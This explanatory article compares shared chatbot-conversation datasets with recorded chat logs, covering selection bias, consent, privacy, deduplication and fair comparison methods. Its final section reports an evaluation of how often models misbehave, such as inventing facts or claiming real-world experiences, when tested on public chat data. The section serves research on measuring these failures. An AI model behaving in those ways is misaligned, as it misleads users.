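# User-shared chatbot conversations and chat logs: how the two kinds of dataset differ and what models trained on them inherit

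## Where shared conversations and chat logs come from

Researchers who want to know what people ask AI chatbots, or who want to train a chatbot of their own, mostly use public datasets of conversations. Some of these datasets contain conversations that users chose to publish, while others are logs from services that record every conversation. Suppose someone has a hundred chats with a chatbot over a few months. Most are requests to reword emails or fix spreadsheet formulas, but in one the chatbot answers tax questions as a pirate. If the user publishes only the pirate chat, that is the only one of the hundred that a dataset of published chats will contain. If the same person had used a service that records everything, the dataset would contain all hundred, and the pirate chat would be one per cent of them.

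A *shared corpus* is a dataset of conversations that users published one by one through a sharing tool or a public link. ShareGPT, ShareChat and sharetrawl are shared corpora. A *chat log corpus* contains the conversations on a service whose users agreed in advance to have them recorded and released. WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M are the best known. Both kinds differ from *production data*, the private record that a company such as OpenAI keeps of conversations on its own product.

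Language models, the programs behind chatbots, read and write text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. An *exchange* is one user message and the reply to it. Several papers call this a turn, while others call each message a turn, so the same conversation can have four turns in one paper and eight in another. *Fine-tuning* means further training an existing model on a smaller dataset, here one of conversations. The *answering model* is the chatbot that wrote the replies, which make up much of the text in a dataset. Each dataset has a different answering model.

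### Conversations that users published

When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, its users shared conversations as screenshots. Within days, two developers, Steven Tey and Dom Eccleston, released ShareGPT, a browser extension that turned a ChatGPT conversation into a permanent web link. In his launch post, reproduced in *New ShareGPT Tool Turns ChatGPT Conversations into Sharable Links*, Tey invited people to share their "wildest" conversations with one click. People used the tool more than 4,500 times in its first few days. Eccleston's Chrome Web Store page for the extension, *ShareGPT*, also uses the word "wildest" and lists 40,000 users. The project's README, copied on the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms, also lists a public page for browsing other people's chats, with favourites and comments.

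Chats posted on ShareGPT could find an audience, and the site invited users to share wild ones. It is unclear how closely users followed that invitation. The sample record on the dataset's card is an ordinary chat in which a user asks for help with SAS, a statistics package, and then asks about importing a file.

Someone other than the extension's developers created the dataset that researchers call ShareGPT, by copying conversations in bulk through the extension's API (an interface that let other programs fetch them) before the API shut down. According to the *Dataset Card for ShareGPT52K90K*, this was allegedly an anonymous 4chan user. The first release had about 52,000 conversations, and a release of about 90,000 replaced it. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) reports that the extension had gathered over 400,000, so fewer than a quarter reached the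 dataset. The card doesn't explain how the scraper chose them. By 2024 the developers had stopped maintaining the extension, and the dataset remains a fixed snapshot of early ChatGPT, with answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Chatbots later got their own share buttons, and *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collects conversations shared through them. People post the links on X, Reddit and Discord. Watching all of those sites was impractical, so the team searched the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's store of saved web pages, for addresses that fit the pattern of a share link. An automated browser then opened each page and saved the conversation, along with details such as cited sources and Claude's visible reasoning. The dataset has 142,808 conversations with 660,293 exchanges: 102,740 conversations from ChatGPT, 17,305 from the search chatbot Perplexity, 14,415 from Grok, 7,402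 from Gemini and 946 from Claude.

ShareChat's conversations date from April 2023 to October 2025, but the range differs by platform. ChatGPT's conversations end in August 2025 and Grok's begin in December 2024, so comparing the two partly means comparing 2023 with 2025, as Yan and colleagues warn. ShareChat also has more than one release. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) uses a language-filtered version, downloaded in August 2026, that holds 129,584 conversations.

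The newest and largest shared corpus is *sharetrawl*, which extends ShareChat and held 244,484 conversations from nine platforms on 9 September 2026. Its maintainers add to it every week by looking for links in web archives, the records of security services that scan web addresses, public code, forums and social networks such as Reddit and Bluesky, and articles on the Chinese platform WeChat. ChatGPT supplies 114,198 of the conversations and Grok 80,297, or about a third, compared with a tenth in ShareChat. The maintainers say the platform mix reflects which conversations they can find, not how many people use each chatbot.

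Of sharetrawl's links, 75,226 (31%) came from ShareChat's list, so a pattern found in both corpora does not count as two independent findings. Sharetrawl also has a field for where the maintainers found each link, which ShareGPT and ShareChat both lack. The field is missing for more than a third of the conversations, mostly those found earliest, but where it exists, researchers can check whether links from code repositories lead to different conversations than links from Reddit.

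### Conversations that a service recorded

LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a website where visitors could try language models for free and without an account. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) ran the site on their own hardware and released one million conversations collected from April to August 2023, involving 25 models and 210,479 distinct IP addresses. Visitors could talk to a single model, compare two models of their choice, or enter the "battle" mode of Chatbot Arena, in which two anonymous models answered side by side and the visitor voted for the better one. The team regularly published a leaderboard of the models to keep people coming back.

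That set-up attracted mostly hobbyists and researchers who wanted to test the latest models, according to Zheng and colleagues, and people testing a model may not ask what they would ask at work. Some clusters of near-identical prompts appeared to the team to come from scripts that submitted them in batches. The site's default model was Vicuna, an open model that its makers had fine-tuned on ShareGPT conversations. Its 13-billion-parameter version wrote the replies in 490,712 conversations, so nearly half of the conversations in this chat log corpus contain replies from a model that had itself learned from a shared corpus. This makes little difference to the users' side of the conversation, but it means the two kinds of data are not fully separate for a study of how chatbots reply.

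*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) collected conversations by offering free access to two chatbots, one running GPT-3.5-Turbo and the other GPT-4. Both were on Hugging Face Spaces, a site that hosts demonstrations of AI models. Anyone could use them without an account if they agreed to the collection and release of their chats. The GPT-4 service was unavailable from July to October 2023 because the budget ran out, so the corpus has only GPT-3.5-Turbo conversations from those months.

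The conversations are also partly a reconstruction. The server stored single exchanges, each with the history that preceded it, and the team stitched 2,713,695 of these into 1,054,528 conversations by matching their text, IP addresses and browser details. They held back 14,743 for WildBench, a test of language models, which left 1,039,785 for release, from 204,736 IP addresses between April 2023 and May 2024. (The same paper elsewhere gives the total as 1,009,245, so a careful reader may meet either figure.)

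A log of every conversation on a service covers only the people who use that service. Ai2, the institute that hosts WildChat, expects its users to be mainly developers and people with ties to the IT sector, because they are the people who visit Hugging Face. Links to the service also circulated on Reddit, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that anonymity drew people who wanted conversations they would avoid on a site where they could be identified. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared WildChat with private Microsoft data and found that WildChat had a large share of expert "power" users.

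### ShareLM, the case in between

ShareLM is a browser plugin, like ShareGPT, but it uploads conversations by default, whereas ShareGPT users had to click to publish one. Once someone installs ShareLM and accepts its terms, it collects each conversation on the chat sites it supports, keeps it on the user's computer for 24 hours, and then uploads it. Before the upload, the user can read through the day's chats and delete any of them. A banner across the top of the page shows that the plugin is recording and has a button to pause it.

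This selection is milder, but it still exists. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked ten people to try the plugin, half said they had opened its list of conversations to rate or delete some. Nobody knows which conversations a larger group would delete, but the obvious guess is embarrassing ones and ones with private details. The team also conceded in 2024 that the number of users was "still not large".

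The name "ShareLM data" can mislead readers, because a result from the whole ShareLM collection is mostly a result about chat logs. The collection merges existing datasets into a common format and adds the ShareLM plugin's own chats. In 2024 it had over 2.3 million conversations from more than 40 models. Its two large sources are WildChat and Chatbot Arena. It also includes collections from paid or recruited participants, such as PRISM, in which people born in 75 countries talked to 21 models and rated them.

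### The chain of selections

*Selection* is any process that makes some conversations more likely than others to enter a dataset. Every corpus here involves more than one such process. People choose a service, decide what to type into it, and, in a shared corpus, decide what to publish. A crawler or server log then has to capture the conversation, and the curators have to keep it.

| Corpus | Who uses the service | What they know while typing | Act of publishing | Route into the dataset | What the curators take out |
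|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | ChatGPT users with the extension | Nothing of a dataset | One click for each chat | Bulk copy through the API | No documented removals |
| ShareChat | Users of five commercial chatbots | Nothing of a dataset | A public link for each chat | Search of a web archive | Personal details within the text |
| sharetrawl | Users of nine commercial chatbots | Nothing of a dataset | A public link for each chat | Archives, scanners, code, forums, social networks | Child-safety material; chats that people ask to have removed |
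| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Visitors to a model-testing site | Terms of use allow release | None | The site's own log | Whole conversations with personal details |
| WildChat | Visitors to a free ChatGPT page | Two notices about release | None | The site's own log | Personal details; WildBench chats; in some releases, flagged content |
| ShareLM plugin | People who install it | A banner shows the recording | None, but users can delete for 24 hours | Automatic upload | Names, addresses, phone numbers |

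The effects multiply. Take one kind of conversation, say, the strange ones. Their weight in a shared corpus is proportional to

u × s × f × k,

where u is their share of all use, s is the *sharing rate* (the probability that a user publishes a conversation of this kind), f is the chance that a crawler finds the link, and k is the chance that the curators keep it. Imagine that 10 of a user's 100 chats are strange and 90 are plain, and that the user publishes one of each. The sharing rate is then 1 in 10 for strange chats and 1 in 90 for plain ones. With equal luck at the later steps, strange chats go from a tenth of use to half of the corpus. And the corpus alone can never reveal this, since the 98 chats that would give it away are not in it.

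In a chat log corpus, s and f are both close to 1. The problems are instead in u, because it reflects the use of one unusual website, and in k, which can be much lower than people assume.

It is harder to measure how knowing about the recording changes what people type. Yan and colleagues argue that chat logs suffer from observer bias because people who know that researchers will read their conversations behave more respectably than they would in private. They say public links avoid this because users decide to share only after the conversation. This is partly true, but someone who plans to post a funny chat is performing from the first message, and for a more demanding audience than a research team. WildChat also has more sexual and otherwise flagged content than the older public datasets that Zhao and colleagues measured, which suggests that the consent notice did not inhibit its users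 and that anonymity mattered more to them than being observed.

### "Unfiltered" and the versions of WildChat

Papers often describe chat logs as raw, but the logs may already have been filtered. For example, *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) presents WildChat as "unfiltered, unsolicited conversations". Personal details and the WildBench chats had already been removed from the release it used, and the study then excluded conversations that began and ended with a refusal and those tagged for explicit or adversarial content. This filtering is not improper, but readers have to find out which particular filter is absent when a paper calls its logs raw or unfiltered.

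Releases differ in how they remove personal data. Zheng and colleagues tried to drop every conversation that contained such data and left the remaining text unchanged. Zhao and colleagues, and later Yan and colleagues, kept the conversations but used Microsoft's Presidio software to mask names, phone numbers, emails and links. Dropping whole conversations presumably removes many CVs and cover letters from a corpus, while masking keeps them with gaps in the text. Releases also differ in how they handle flagged content, meaning text that an automatic classifier marks as sexual, violent, hateful or otherwise harmful. LMSYS-Chat-1M keeps it and attaches the classifier's labels, and sharetrawl advertises it, except for child-safety material, which an automatic screen withholds before every update.

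WildChat needs the most care, because its later versions go by confusing names. The collection continued after the 2024 paper and grew to some 4.8 million conversations by the end of July 2025. There are two releases of this larger set, the openly available WildChat-4.8M and a gated version called WildChat-4.8M-Full, and the literature gives at least three accounts of them:

- *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) describes WildChat-4.8M as around 4.8 million conversations.
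- *Developer-LLM Conversations* (2025) gives 3.2 million conversations from 1.8 million users, and *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) gives exactly 3,199,860 and calls them the non-toxic subset.
- The sharetrawl card names "WildChat-Full" as an example of a dataset that redacts harmful output.

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes the open release of WildChat-4.8M as the Full version minus 1.54 million conversations that a classifier flagged as toxic. The removed and remaining conversations add up to about 4.74 million, close to the number in the name. The open version therefore contains only about 3.2 million conversations, roughly a third fewer than the Full version, which keeps the harmful material. The sharetrawl card seems to have the two versions reversed. The open version is more heavily filtered for harmful content than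 sharetrawl, although one would expect a chat log to be less filtered than a collection of shared links.

Size is also misleading in other ways. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators* started from the 3,199,860 open conversations and removed exact duplicates, which left 2,869,082. Of these, 758,979 were already in the earlier release, WildChat-1M, so the two releases are not independent samples. Restricting the remainder to English left 1,016,665, and filtering out prompts that repeat the same seven-word sequences left 247,830.

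Much of the repetition comes from programs. Hicke and Tomlinson traced huge spikes late in the collection period to identical templates for jobs such as translation, and they limited their main analysis to conversations from before September 2024. *A paradox of AI fluency* estimates that over 200,000 transcripts come from what looks like a single automated agent used to get free GPT replies. Free access without an account evidently attracts scripts even more than people. The "1.8 million users" are hashed IP addresses rather than individual people, since one person can have several addresses and an office can share one.

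### What the users agreed to

WildChat asked users for consent twice. They first saw a page on what data the service would collect, how long it might keep the data and with whom it might share them. A pop-up followed, which *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) considers the clearer of the two: "By clicking OK, I agree that my data may be published or shared." LMSYS-Chat-1M relied on users' acceptance of its terms of use. ShareLM's terms disclose the most. They state that the purpose is an open dataset, warn users that the content of a chat may identify them, and acknowledge that deletion after a release will not remove copies that others have already downloaded.

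A person who creates a share link agrees to let anyone with the link read the page. Yan and colleagues rightly stress that users created their links voluntarily and that the team bypassed no login. But creating a link does not imply consent to inclusion in a research corpus, and in 2025 it became clear that many users had not even understood that their pages were public.

OpenAI quietly added a setting that let users make shared ChatGPT conversations discoverable by search engines, then removed it, as Morris (2025) reported on 5 August in *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google*. According to Search Engine Land, OpenAI judged that the risk of accidental oversharing outweighed the benefit. By the time the setting was removed, a researcher had scraped nearly 100,000 of the indexed conversations. 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable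 on Google* reports that they included alleged non-disclosure agreements, discussions of confidential contracts, people trying to make sense of their relationships, and many requests for LinkedIn posts.

ChatGPT was not the only chatbot with this problem. Fortune (2025) reported that Grok's share button carried no notice that chats could become public, and that many users of Meta's AI app did not realise that its share feature posted their chats to a public feed. Removing shared chats from Google did not make them private again. Share links from ChatGPT, Grok, Claude, Copilot, Mistral and Qwen were still in the Internet Archive afterwards, as the website julian-b.xyz reported in 2025 under the title *I scraped every public LLM chat so you didn't have to*. ShareChat's links come from the same archive.

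The episode is relevant to what shared corpora contain, as well as to whether anyone should use them. According to the sharetrawl card, people share "what is interesting, impressive, funny, or outrageous", which is surely the main tendency. But a draft contract doesn't fit that description. Some conversations are in the corpora because a user wanted to send a link to one colleague or misread a button, and these are probably closer to everyday use than the ones people chose to show off. No one has counted how many there are.

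*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, by Tran, Lu and colleagues, surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users, 82% of whom rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. Each user judged 30 short scenarios in which someone passed on their ChatGPT history, with the details varied at random. Who received the data and for what purpose made no detectable difference, and one of the purposes was creating a public dataset for AI research. Prior consent, anonymity and the removal of personal details did make a difference. The scenarios were imaginary, but by these criteria WildChat does best of the large corpora. ShareChat removes personal details but didn't ask users for consent, and ShareGPT neither removed the details nor asked.

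Personal data can be partly removed after a dataset is released. When researchers found personal information in WildChat that the software had missed, its creators removed that too. The sharetrawl maintainers remove conversations on request at the next weekly update and also erase the dataset's earlier versions. Nobody handles such requests for ShareGPT. Tran and colleagues attribute its withdrawal to the social security numbers and other personal data in it, but a copy remains on Hugging Face. The copy's dataset card lists no curators. According to the card, the data should hold "little or no personal information" because ChatGPT warns its users not to type any.

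## Setting up a fair comparison

Suppose a researcher finds a behaviour in 0.5% of shared conversations and wants to know how common it is in ordinary use. The answer depends on how readily people share conversations that contain it.

### The selection rule

The rule is easiest to state in *odds*, the number of cases with a feature divided by the number without it. A feature in one chat out of ten has odds of 1 to 9.

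odds in the shared corpus = odds in all use × (sharing rate with the feature ÷ sharing rate without it)

If A chats have the feature and B do not, and users publish a fraction s₁ of the first group and s₀ of the second, the corpus receives A × s₁ chats with the feature and B × s₀ without it. Dividing the first number by the second gives the rule. Crawlers and curators also keep only a fraction of each group, so the ratio s₁/s₀ can include their selection as well.

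A behaviour that occurs in 1 of every 10,000 chats would appear in about 1 of every 200 shared chats if users were 50 times as likely to share the chats that contain it. Out of a million chats, 100 contain the behaviour. If users publish one in 10 of those and one in 500 of the rest, the corpus gets 10 chats with the behaviour and about 2,000 without it.

A rare feature's percentage grows by nearly the full ratio, here almost 50 times. A common feature has less room to grow, so at the same ratio, one found in half of all chats would appear in 98% of shared ones, less than double. Shared corpora therefore exaggerate rare behaviours most in relative terms, and those are often the ones people look for.

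The rule can't be applied in reverse using shared data alone, because the rate in shared chats depends on two unknowns, how common the behaviour is and how readily people share chats that contain it. A rate of 0.5% could come from a behaviour in 1 of 10,000 chats that people share 50 times as readily as others. It could also come from a behaviour in 1 of 200 chats that people share at the ordinary rate, or in about 1 of 21 chats that people share at a tenth of that rate because the behaviour embarrasses them. Collecting ten times as many shared chats would only measure the 0.5% more precisely.

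Knowing what fraction of all chats users share barely helps either. If they published 0.1% of their chats, the true rate could be as low as 5 in a million, if they published every chat with the behaviour, or as high as 99.9%, if nearly every unpublished chat has it. A researcher needs either a sample that doesn't depend on users sharing their chats or outside evidence about the ratio. If that evidence put the ratio between 5 and 50, the 0.5% would correspond to a true rate between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000.

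*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) provides real figures for applying the rule. It used the same classifier on the user messages of 4.3 million conversations and found political content in 3.3% of WildChat's conversations, 3.9% of LMSYS-Chat-1M's and 18.7% of ShareChat's. If WildChat represented all chatbot use and sharing were the only difference between it and ShareChat, people would be sharing political chats 6.7 times as readily as other chats. With LMSYS-Chat-1M as the baseline, the ratio would be 5.7.

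But ShareChat's conversations also come partly from other chatbots, other years and other people, and one of the chatbots, Grok, is built into X, where people often argue about politics. The figure of 6.7 reflects these differences as well as sharing, so a fair comparison requires removing as many of them as possible before drawing conclusions about sharing.

### Choosing the unit

A rate can be per conversation, per exchange, per message or per user. If two papers use different units, their figures can differ even on identical data.

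Zu counts a conversation as political if any user message in it is political, so longer conversations have more chances to qualify. If 2% of messages were political and scattered at random, 2% of one-message conversations would count as political, and 18% of ten-message conversations would. In Zu's data, ShareChat conversations average 4.59 user messages and WildChat conversations average 1.61, so the difference in length could have produced part of the gap.

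Length does not explain the gap in political content, which remains when conversations of similar length are compared. Among conversations with a single user message, Zu found political content in 16.3% for ShareChat and 2.6% for WildChat. Among those with eleven or more, the figures were 28.7% and 12.4%. Under the selection rule, these figures imply a sharing ratio of 7.3 for the short conversations and 2.8 for the long ones, so a single ratio doesn't describe even this one feature.

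Counting exchanges or messages avoids the problem of extra chances, but it gives one conversation of 200 exchanges as much weight as 200 single-exchange ones. Counting users gives each person equal weight, which claims about "what people do" often require. This is approximately possible with WildChat but mostly not with ShareChat, because its paper gives a number of users only for Perplexity.

### Matching model, date, language and country

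The datasets do not record the same things about each conversation, which limits what anyone can match.

| | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M | ShareChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | All conversations | None | 98.9% of conversations |
| Country | 93.2% of conversations | None | None |
| Answering model | Model version | Model name | Platform; version only for ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini |

Unless the datasets are matched on the answering model, a difference between chatbots can be mistaken for a difference between users. Matching on the model's name may not be enough, because companies update models. Zhao and colleagues found that in April and May 2023, WildChat's chatbot replies were flagged as toxic more often than its users' messages. The rate for replies then fell sharply, which they attribute mainly to OpenAI's model update of 27 June. Two samples of GPT-3.5 replies, one from that spring and one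 from the autumn, would therefore differ even if the users had asked the same things.

What users ask for also changes over time. Hicke and Tomlinson classified what WildChat's users wanted between March 2023 and August 2024. Requests to generate text rose from 22.8% to 55.3%, while simple factual look-ups fell from 32.2% to 16.6%. Comparing early WildChat with late WildChat would therefore show a large difference that has nothing to do with sharing. LMSYS-Chat-1M has no dates on individual conversations, so the best available match is to limit the other dataset to the five months of 2023 that it covers. The newest chats in *sharetrawl* have no public counterpart, because WildChat-4.8M stops in July 2025.

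Language affects topics, lengths and the accuracy of classifiers. English makes up 92% of the exchanges in ShareGPT and 53% in WildChat, where Chinese and Russian together account for another quarter. In ShareChat, the second most common language is Japanese, at 18% of conversations. If ShareChat and WildChat aren't matched by language, a comparison of their topics would partly reflect differences between Japanese and Russian speakers. The usual remedy is to keep only English, which limits the findings to English.

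Country is the hardest to match because ShareChat has no such field. Restricting only WildChat, which does have one, can make the comparison worse. Zu found political content in 2.3% of WildChat conversations from North America and 5.8% of those from sub-Saharan Africa. Restricting WildChat to North America would widen its political gap with ShareChat from under sixfold to eightfold, though nothing about sharing had changed. It is better to report the result with and without the restriction and show how much it changes.

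Where exact matching would leave too few conversations, researchers can adjust statistically. Zu's regression controls for conversation length, whether the conversation is in English, and the broad group of model. This reduces the gap between ShareChat's political share and WildChat's only slightly, from 15.4 to 13.2 percentage points, but the regression doesn't control for date or country. It can also do little to correct for the inclusion of Grok, Gemini and Perplexity in ShareChat, because WildChat has no conversations with them to compare.

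### Removing near-duplicates and capping heavy users

Scripted traffic left in a chat log can make a task such as translation look more popular with human users than it is. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), which trained models to imitate users, counted seven-word sequences in the opening prompts of WildChat and inspected the most common ones by hand. One template appeared in 81,196 conversations. Removing the near-duplicates left 384,336 conversations.

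*From Chat Logs to Collective Insights* (2025) used MinHash to remove near-duplicates from WildChat, which cut about 990,000 conversations to 520,000. MinHash gives each text a short fingerprint, and texts that share many short sequences get similar fingerprints, so a computer can find them without comparing every pair. No single size is correct for a de-duplicated WildChat, so a fair comparison has to use the same method and threshold on both datasets.

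A fair comparison requires removing more than identical texts. Zu removed duplicate user texts but still had 3,176,122 WildChat conversations, nearly the whole open release, so most of the templated traffic must still be there. If half of WildChat consisted of templates with no political content, removing them would double its political share from 3.3% to 6.6%, and ShareChat's share would be 2.8 times as high instead of 5.7 times.

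Heavy users are a separate problem, since one person can dominate a dataset without using a script. *AI Fiction in the Wild* found fiction in 34% of the English conversations in the first WildChat release, but in only 7.1% when it kept one conversation per user. Among the users who wrote fiction, 2% produced over 80% of the fiction conversations. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from the 34% figure that a third of users write fiction.

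One of those users revised the same story, about a news editor who travels back to 1994, in more than 30 conversations over several days. A near-duplicate filter might well delete most of them as templated text, although a person wrote them and evidently cared how the story came out. Researchers who filter repeated text should therefore check what the filter removes, and should cap conversations per user in a separate step.

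The cap depends on recognising users, and hashed IP addresses identify them unreliably. Zhao and colleagues noticed that some users' addresses changed in the middle of a conversation. The request headers, which describe the browser and its languages, rarely changed, so *From Chat Logs to Collective Insights* combined them with the addresses. Hicke and Tomlinson instead dropped addresses linked to more than three countries, states or languages, or to more than 161 conversations. This removed only 3,099 of more than 1.8 million addresses, but those held 677,000 conversations, about a fifth of the open release.

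Shared corpora rarely identify users, so a researcher usually can't apply the same per-user cap to both datasets. The researcher can instead run the comparison twice, with WildChat capped and uncapped. If the conclusion changes, it depended on WildChat's heavy users.

### Using the same instruments

A *tokenizer* is the program that cuts text into tokens. Different tokenizers cut the same text into different numbers of tokens, so lengths in tokens are comparable only if the same tokenizer produced them. Zhao and colleagues and Yan and colleagues both used the tokenizer of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, but a fair comparison still has to match languages. Llama 2's tokenizer was built mainly around English and breaks Chinese or Russian text into more tokens than English text with the same meaning, so some of WildChat's length in tokens is due to its languages.

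Classifiers vary more. Zhao and colleagues ran two toxicity classifiers on the same WildChat user messages. Detoxify, an open model, flagged 8.12% and OpenAI's moderation service flagged 6.05%, but only 3.73% were flagged by both. Scoring one dataset with Detoxify and the other with OpenAI's service would therefore create a gap of about two percentage points even if the messages were identical.

Results from the same brand of classifier may not be comparable, because a hosted service can change between runs. Yan and colleagues ran OpenAI's service on ShareChat and compared the result with percentages from Zhao and colleagues' older table. The table's figure for LMSYS-Chat-1M, 3.08% of user messages, comes from a random sample of 1,000 examples, so it is uncertain by roughly one percentage point either way. ShareChat's 2.9% is well within that range. Re-running one fixed version on both datasets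 takes little effort and avoids differences caused by changes to the classifier.

Topic labels are even harder to compare. Zhao and colleagues put 61.9% of a sample of English opening prompts under "assisting or creative writing", while Yan and colleagues put only 10 to 11% of the messages to ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok under "Writing". The two papers used different classifiers, categories and units, so we can infer almost nothing about the users from the fifty-point gap.

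The same classifier can make more mistakes on one dataset than on the other. Zu had people label 1,000 messages from each corpus, and they agreed with 80% of the classifier's "political" labels in ShareChat and 73% in WildChat. Correcting these errors would probably widen the gap between the datasets a little. A human check needs to cover both datasets and include messages the classifier did not flag, to find the ones it missed.

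A comparison should report medians as well as means, because a few very long conversations can greatly raise a mean. In the data that the next part describes, ShareChat's ChatGPT conversations contain a mean of 7.5 answers with a follow-up from the user, compared with 3.3 in WildChat. The medians are 3 and 2. The typical shared conversation is therefore slightly longer, and a minority are much longer, whereas the means alone could suggest that shared conversations are generally twice as long.

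### A worked case: who questions the chatbot's answers?

*Signals, Evidence, and Context*, by Ahana Biswas and Yu-Ru Lin, studies what users do after a chatbot answers them. It is useful here because it applied the same instruments to a shared corpus and a chat log corpus, though several other differences between the two remained.

Biswas and Lin took English conversations from ShareChat and WildChat-4.8M and paired each answer with the user's next message. They used Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open language model, to label 489,283 of these pairs with a fixed prompt. A pair *qualifies* if the answer contains a checkable claim or recommendation and the user's reply engages with it. In a qualifying pair, the reply is *accepting* if the user simply carries on, *checking* if the user asks for a source or confirmation, and *challenging* if the user says the answer is wrong or proposes a correction. Biswas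 and Lin group checking and challenging as *scrutiny*.

| | ShareChat | WildChat-4.8M |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 44,847 | 53,160 |
| Labelled pairs | 311,591 | 177,692 |
| Mean pairs per conversation | 6.9 | 3.3 |
| Qualifying pairs | 250,523 (80.4%) | 118,121 (66.5%) |
| Scrutiny, as a share of qualifying pairs | 30.3% | 25.2% |

Users in ShareChat questioned the chatbot somewhat more often, but the size of the difference depends on the denominator. As a share of all labelled pairs, scrutiny is about 24% in ShareChat and 17% in WildChat, a gap of more than seven points instead of five. Counting pairs also excludes conversations with only one user message, since a pair needs a second. By Zu's count, these make up 84% of WildChat conversations and 46% of ShareChat's, so the comparison covers a much smaller share of WildChat.

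Scrutiny is also concentrated in some conversations. Among those with at least five qualifying pairs, the most sceptical tenth had scrutiny rates above 70%. A rate per pair can count one long quarrel dozens of times, so if people like to post their quarrels with chatbots, a fairly small number of them could raise ShareChat's figure. A rate per conversation would show whether that happened.

The model's labels are fairly accurate, but not precise enough to give much confidence in a five-point gap. One person reviewed 650 pairs without seeing the model's labels and agreed with 92% of the "challenging" labels, 89% of the "checking" labels and 81% of the "accepting" labels. Biswas and Lin found no significant difference in accuracy between the corpora, but with 100 cases per label from each corpus, they could have missed a moderate one. The review did not measure how many challenges the model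 failed to find.

The second part of the study examines which features of an answer are associated with each kind of reply. For each of eleven features, such as a web link, a hedge or a refusal, a regression estimates how much more likely users are to check or challenge the answer, rather than accept it, when the feature is present. The regression controls for the opening topic, the length of the answer, its position in the conversation and the model. Most features were associated with more checking and more challenging. Expressions of uncertainty leaned slightly towards checking overall, and more clearly in technical help.

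The association with visible reasoning text, which some models display before they reply, reversed between the corpora. In ShareChat, this text was associated with more challenging relative to checking, with a ratio of 0.88 between the two effects, where 1 would mean no preference. In WildChat, the ratio was 1.16, which favours checking. The 95% intervals (0.82 to 0.94 and 1.05 to 1.28) are far apart, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

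Several differences between the datasets remain:

- Biswas and Lin limited WildChat to users in the United States and could not do the same for ShareChat.
- ShareChat's answers come from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, and all of WildChat's come from OpenAI models. (Claude's conversations did not fit the common format and were left out.)
- The WildChat data stop at the end of July 2025, while ShareChat runs to October.
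- The files preserve different things. Perplexity's and Grok's exports keep the sources attached to an answer, and ChatGPT's and Gemini's have no equivalent field.

The last point affects one of the study's main results. Across both corpora, 31.9% of answers referred to research, experts or reports, but only 1.33% contained a written web address. Biswas and Lin acknowledge that some of the missing links may have appeared on the user's screen without being saved in the file.

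The difference in models is enough by itself to account for the gap in scrutiny. Within WildChat, scrutiny ranges from 20.1% after answers from one version of GPT-3.5 to 34.8% after those from a late version of GPT-4o. That spread of almost 15 points is three times the gap between the corpora, and it occurs among conversations nobody chose to share. The versions also differ in date and in what people asked them, so the spread isn't due only to the models. But a slightly different mix of versions could erase the five-point gap or double it, so the gap is consistent with people preferring to share conversations in which they argue with chatbots, but isn't evidence that they do.

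The reversal is even harder to explain by which chats people choose to share. If people share chats with a challenge three times as readily as chats with a check, challenges become more common relative to checks by the same factor with and without reasoning text, so the factor cancels out of the ratio between the two groups. To move the ratio from 1.16 to 0.88, people would have to share chats that challenge an answer with visible reasoning about 1.3 times as readily as their separate preferences for challenges and for visible reasoning predict.

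That is possible, but the difference may have a simpler explanation. According to Yan and colleagues, only Grok and Claude show their thinking text in ShareChat, and this study excluded Claude. So the ShareChat ratio probably describes people arguing with Grok, while the WildChat ratio describes people using OpenAI's models through a plain web page, and the two groups are likely to behave differently.

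Researchers could make a tighter comparison with the existing data by using conversations with the same versions of GPT-4o from the same months in both corpora, keeping English conversations from every country, and reporting scrutiny per conversation as well as per pair. Even then, ShareChat's users had the full ChatGPT product while WildChat's had a bare chat window, and the two services attracted different people. To isolate the effect of sharing, a researcher would need the complete log of one product, with a mark on each conversation that a user published, and only the companies that run the chatbots have that.

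## Checking whether the logs represent ordinary use

A chat log corpus can serve as the baseline for a shared corpus only if people use the logged service much as they use chatbots elsewhere. Otherwise, a difference between the two corpora may come from something unusual about the log. The direct way to check is to compare the log with production data, as OpenAI did for WildChat in June 2026.

### OpenAI's test of WildChat

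OpenAI estimates how often a new model will misbehave with a method it calls Deployment Simulation. OpenAI takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes the last reply from each, has the new model write a replacement, and counts the replacements that show misbehavior. Outside researchers can't do this because the conversations are private. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether WildChat could substitute for them.

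Sheahan and Carroll drew about 100,000 conversations at random from the one-million release and had five OpenAI models (o3 and four models in the GPT-5 series) each write a new final reply. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies for 19 kinds of failure. Eleven involve harmful content, such as harassment or extremism, and eight involve other misbehaviour, such as inventing facts or claiming real-world experiences. They then compared the results with estimates of how often the same models had failed in real ChatGPT use, based on about 200,000 or more conversations per model.

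The sample size limits how rare a failure the test can reliably detect. In a sample of 100,000 replies, a failure needs a true rate of about 0.003% to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

For the three newest models, the rates from WildChat were off by a factor of about three on average. If a model's true failure rate in ChatGPT conversations is 0.1%, a typical WildChat estimate would be 0.03% or 0.3%. Across all five models, 95% of the estimates fell within a factor of 11 of the production rate (1.04 orders of magnitude). For a true rate of 0.1%, that range is 0.009% to 1.1%. These errors were 1.86 times as large as those OpenAI gets when it runs the simulation on its own recent conversations.

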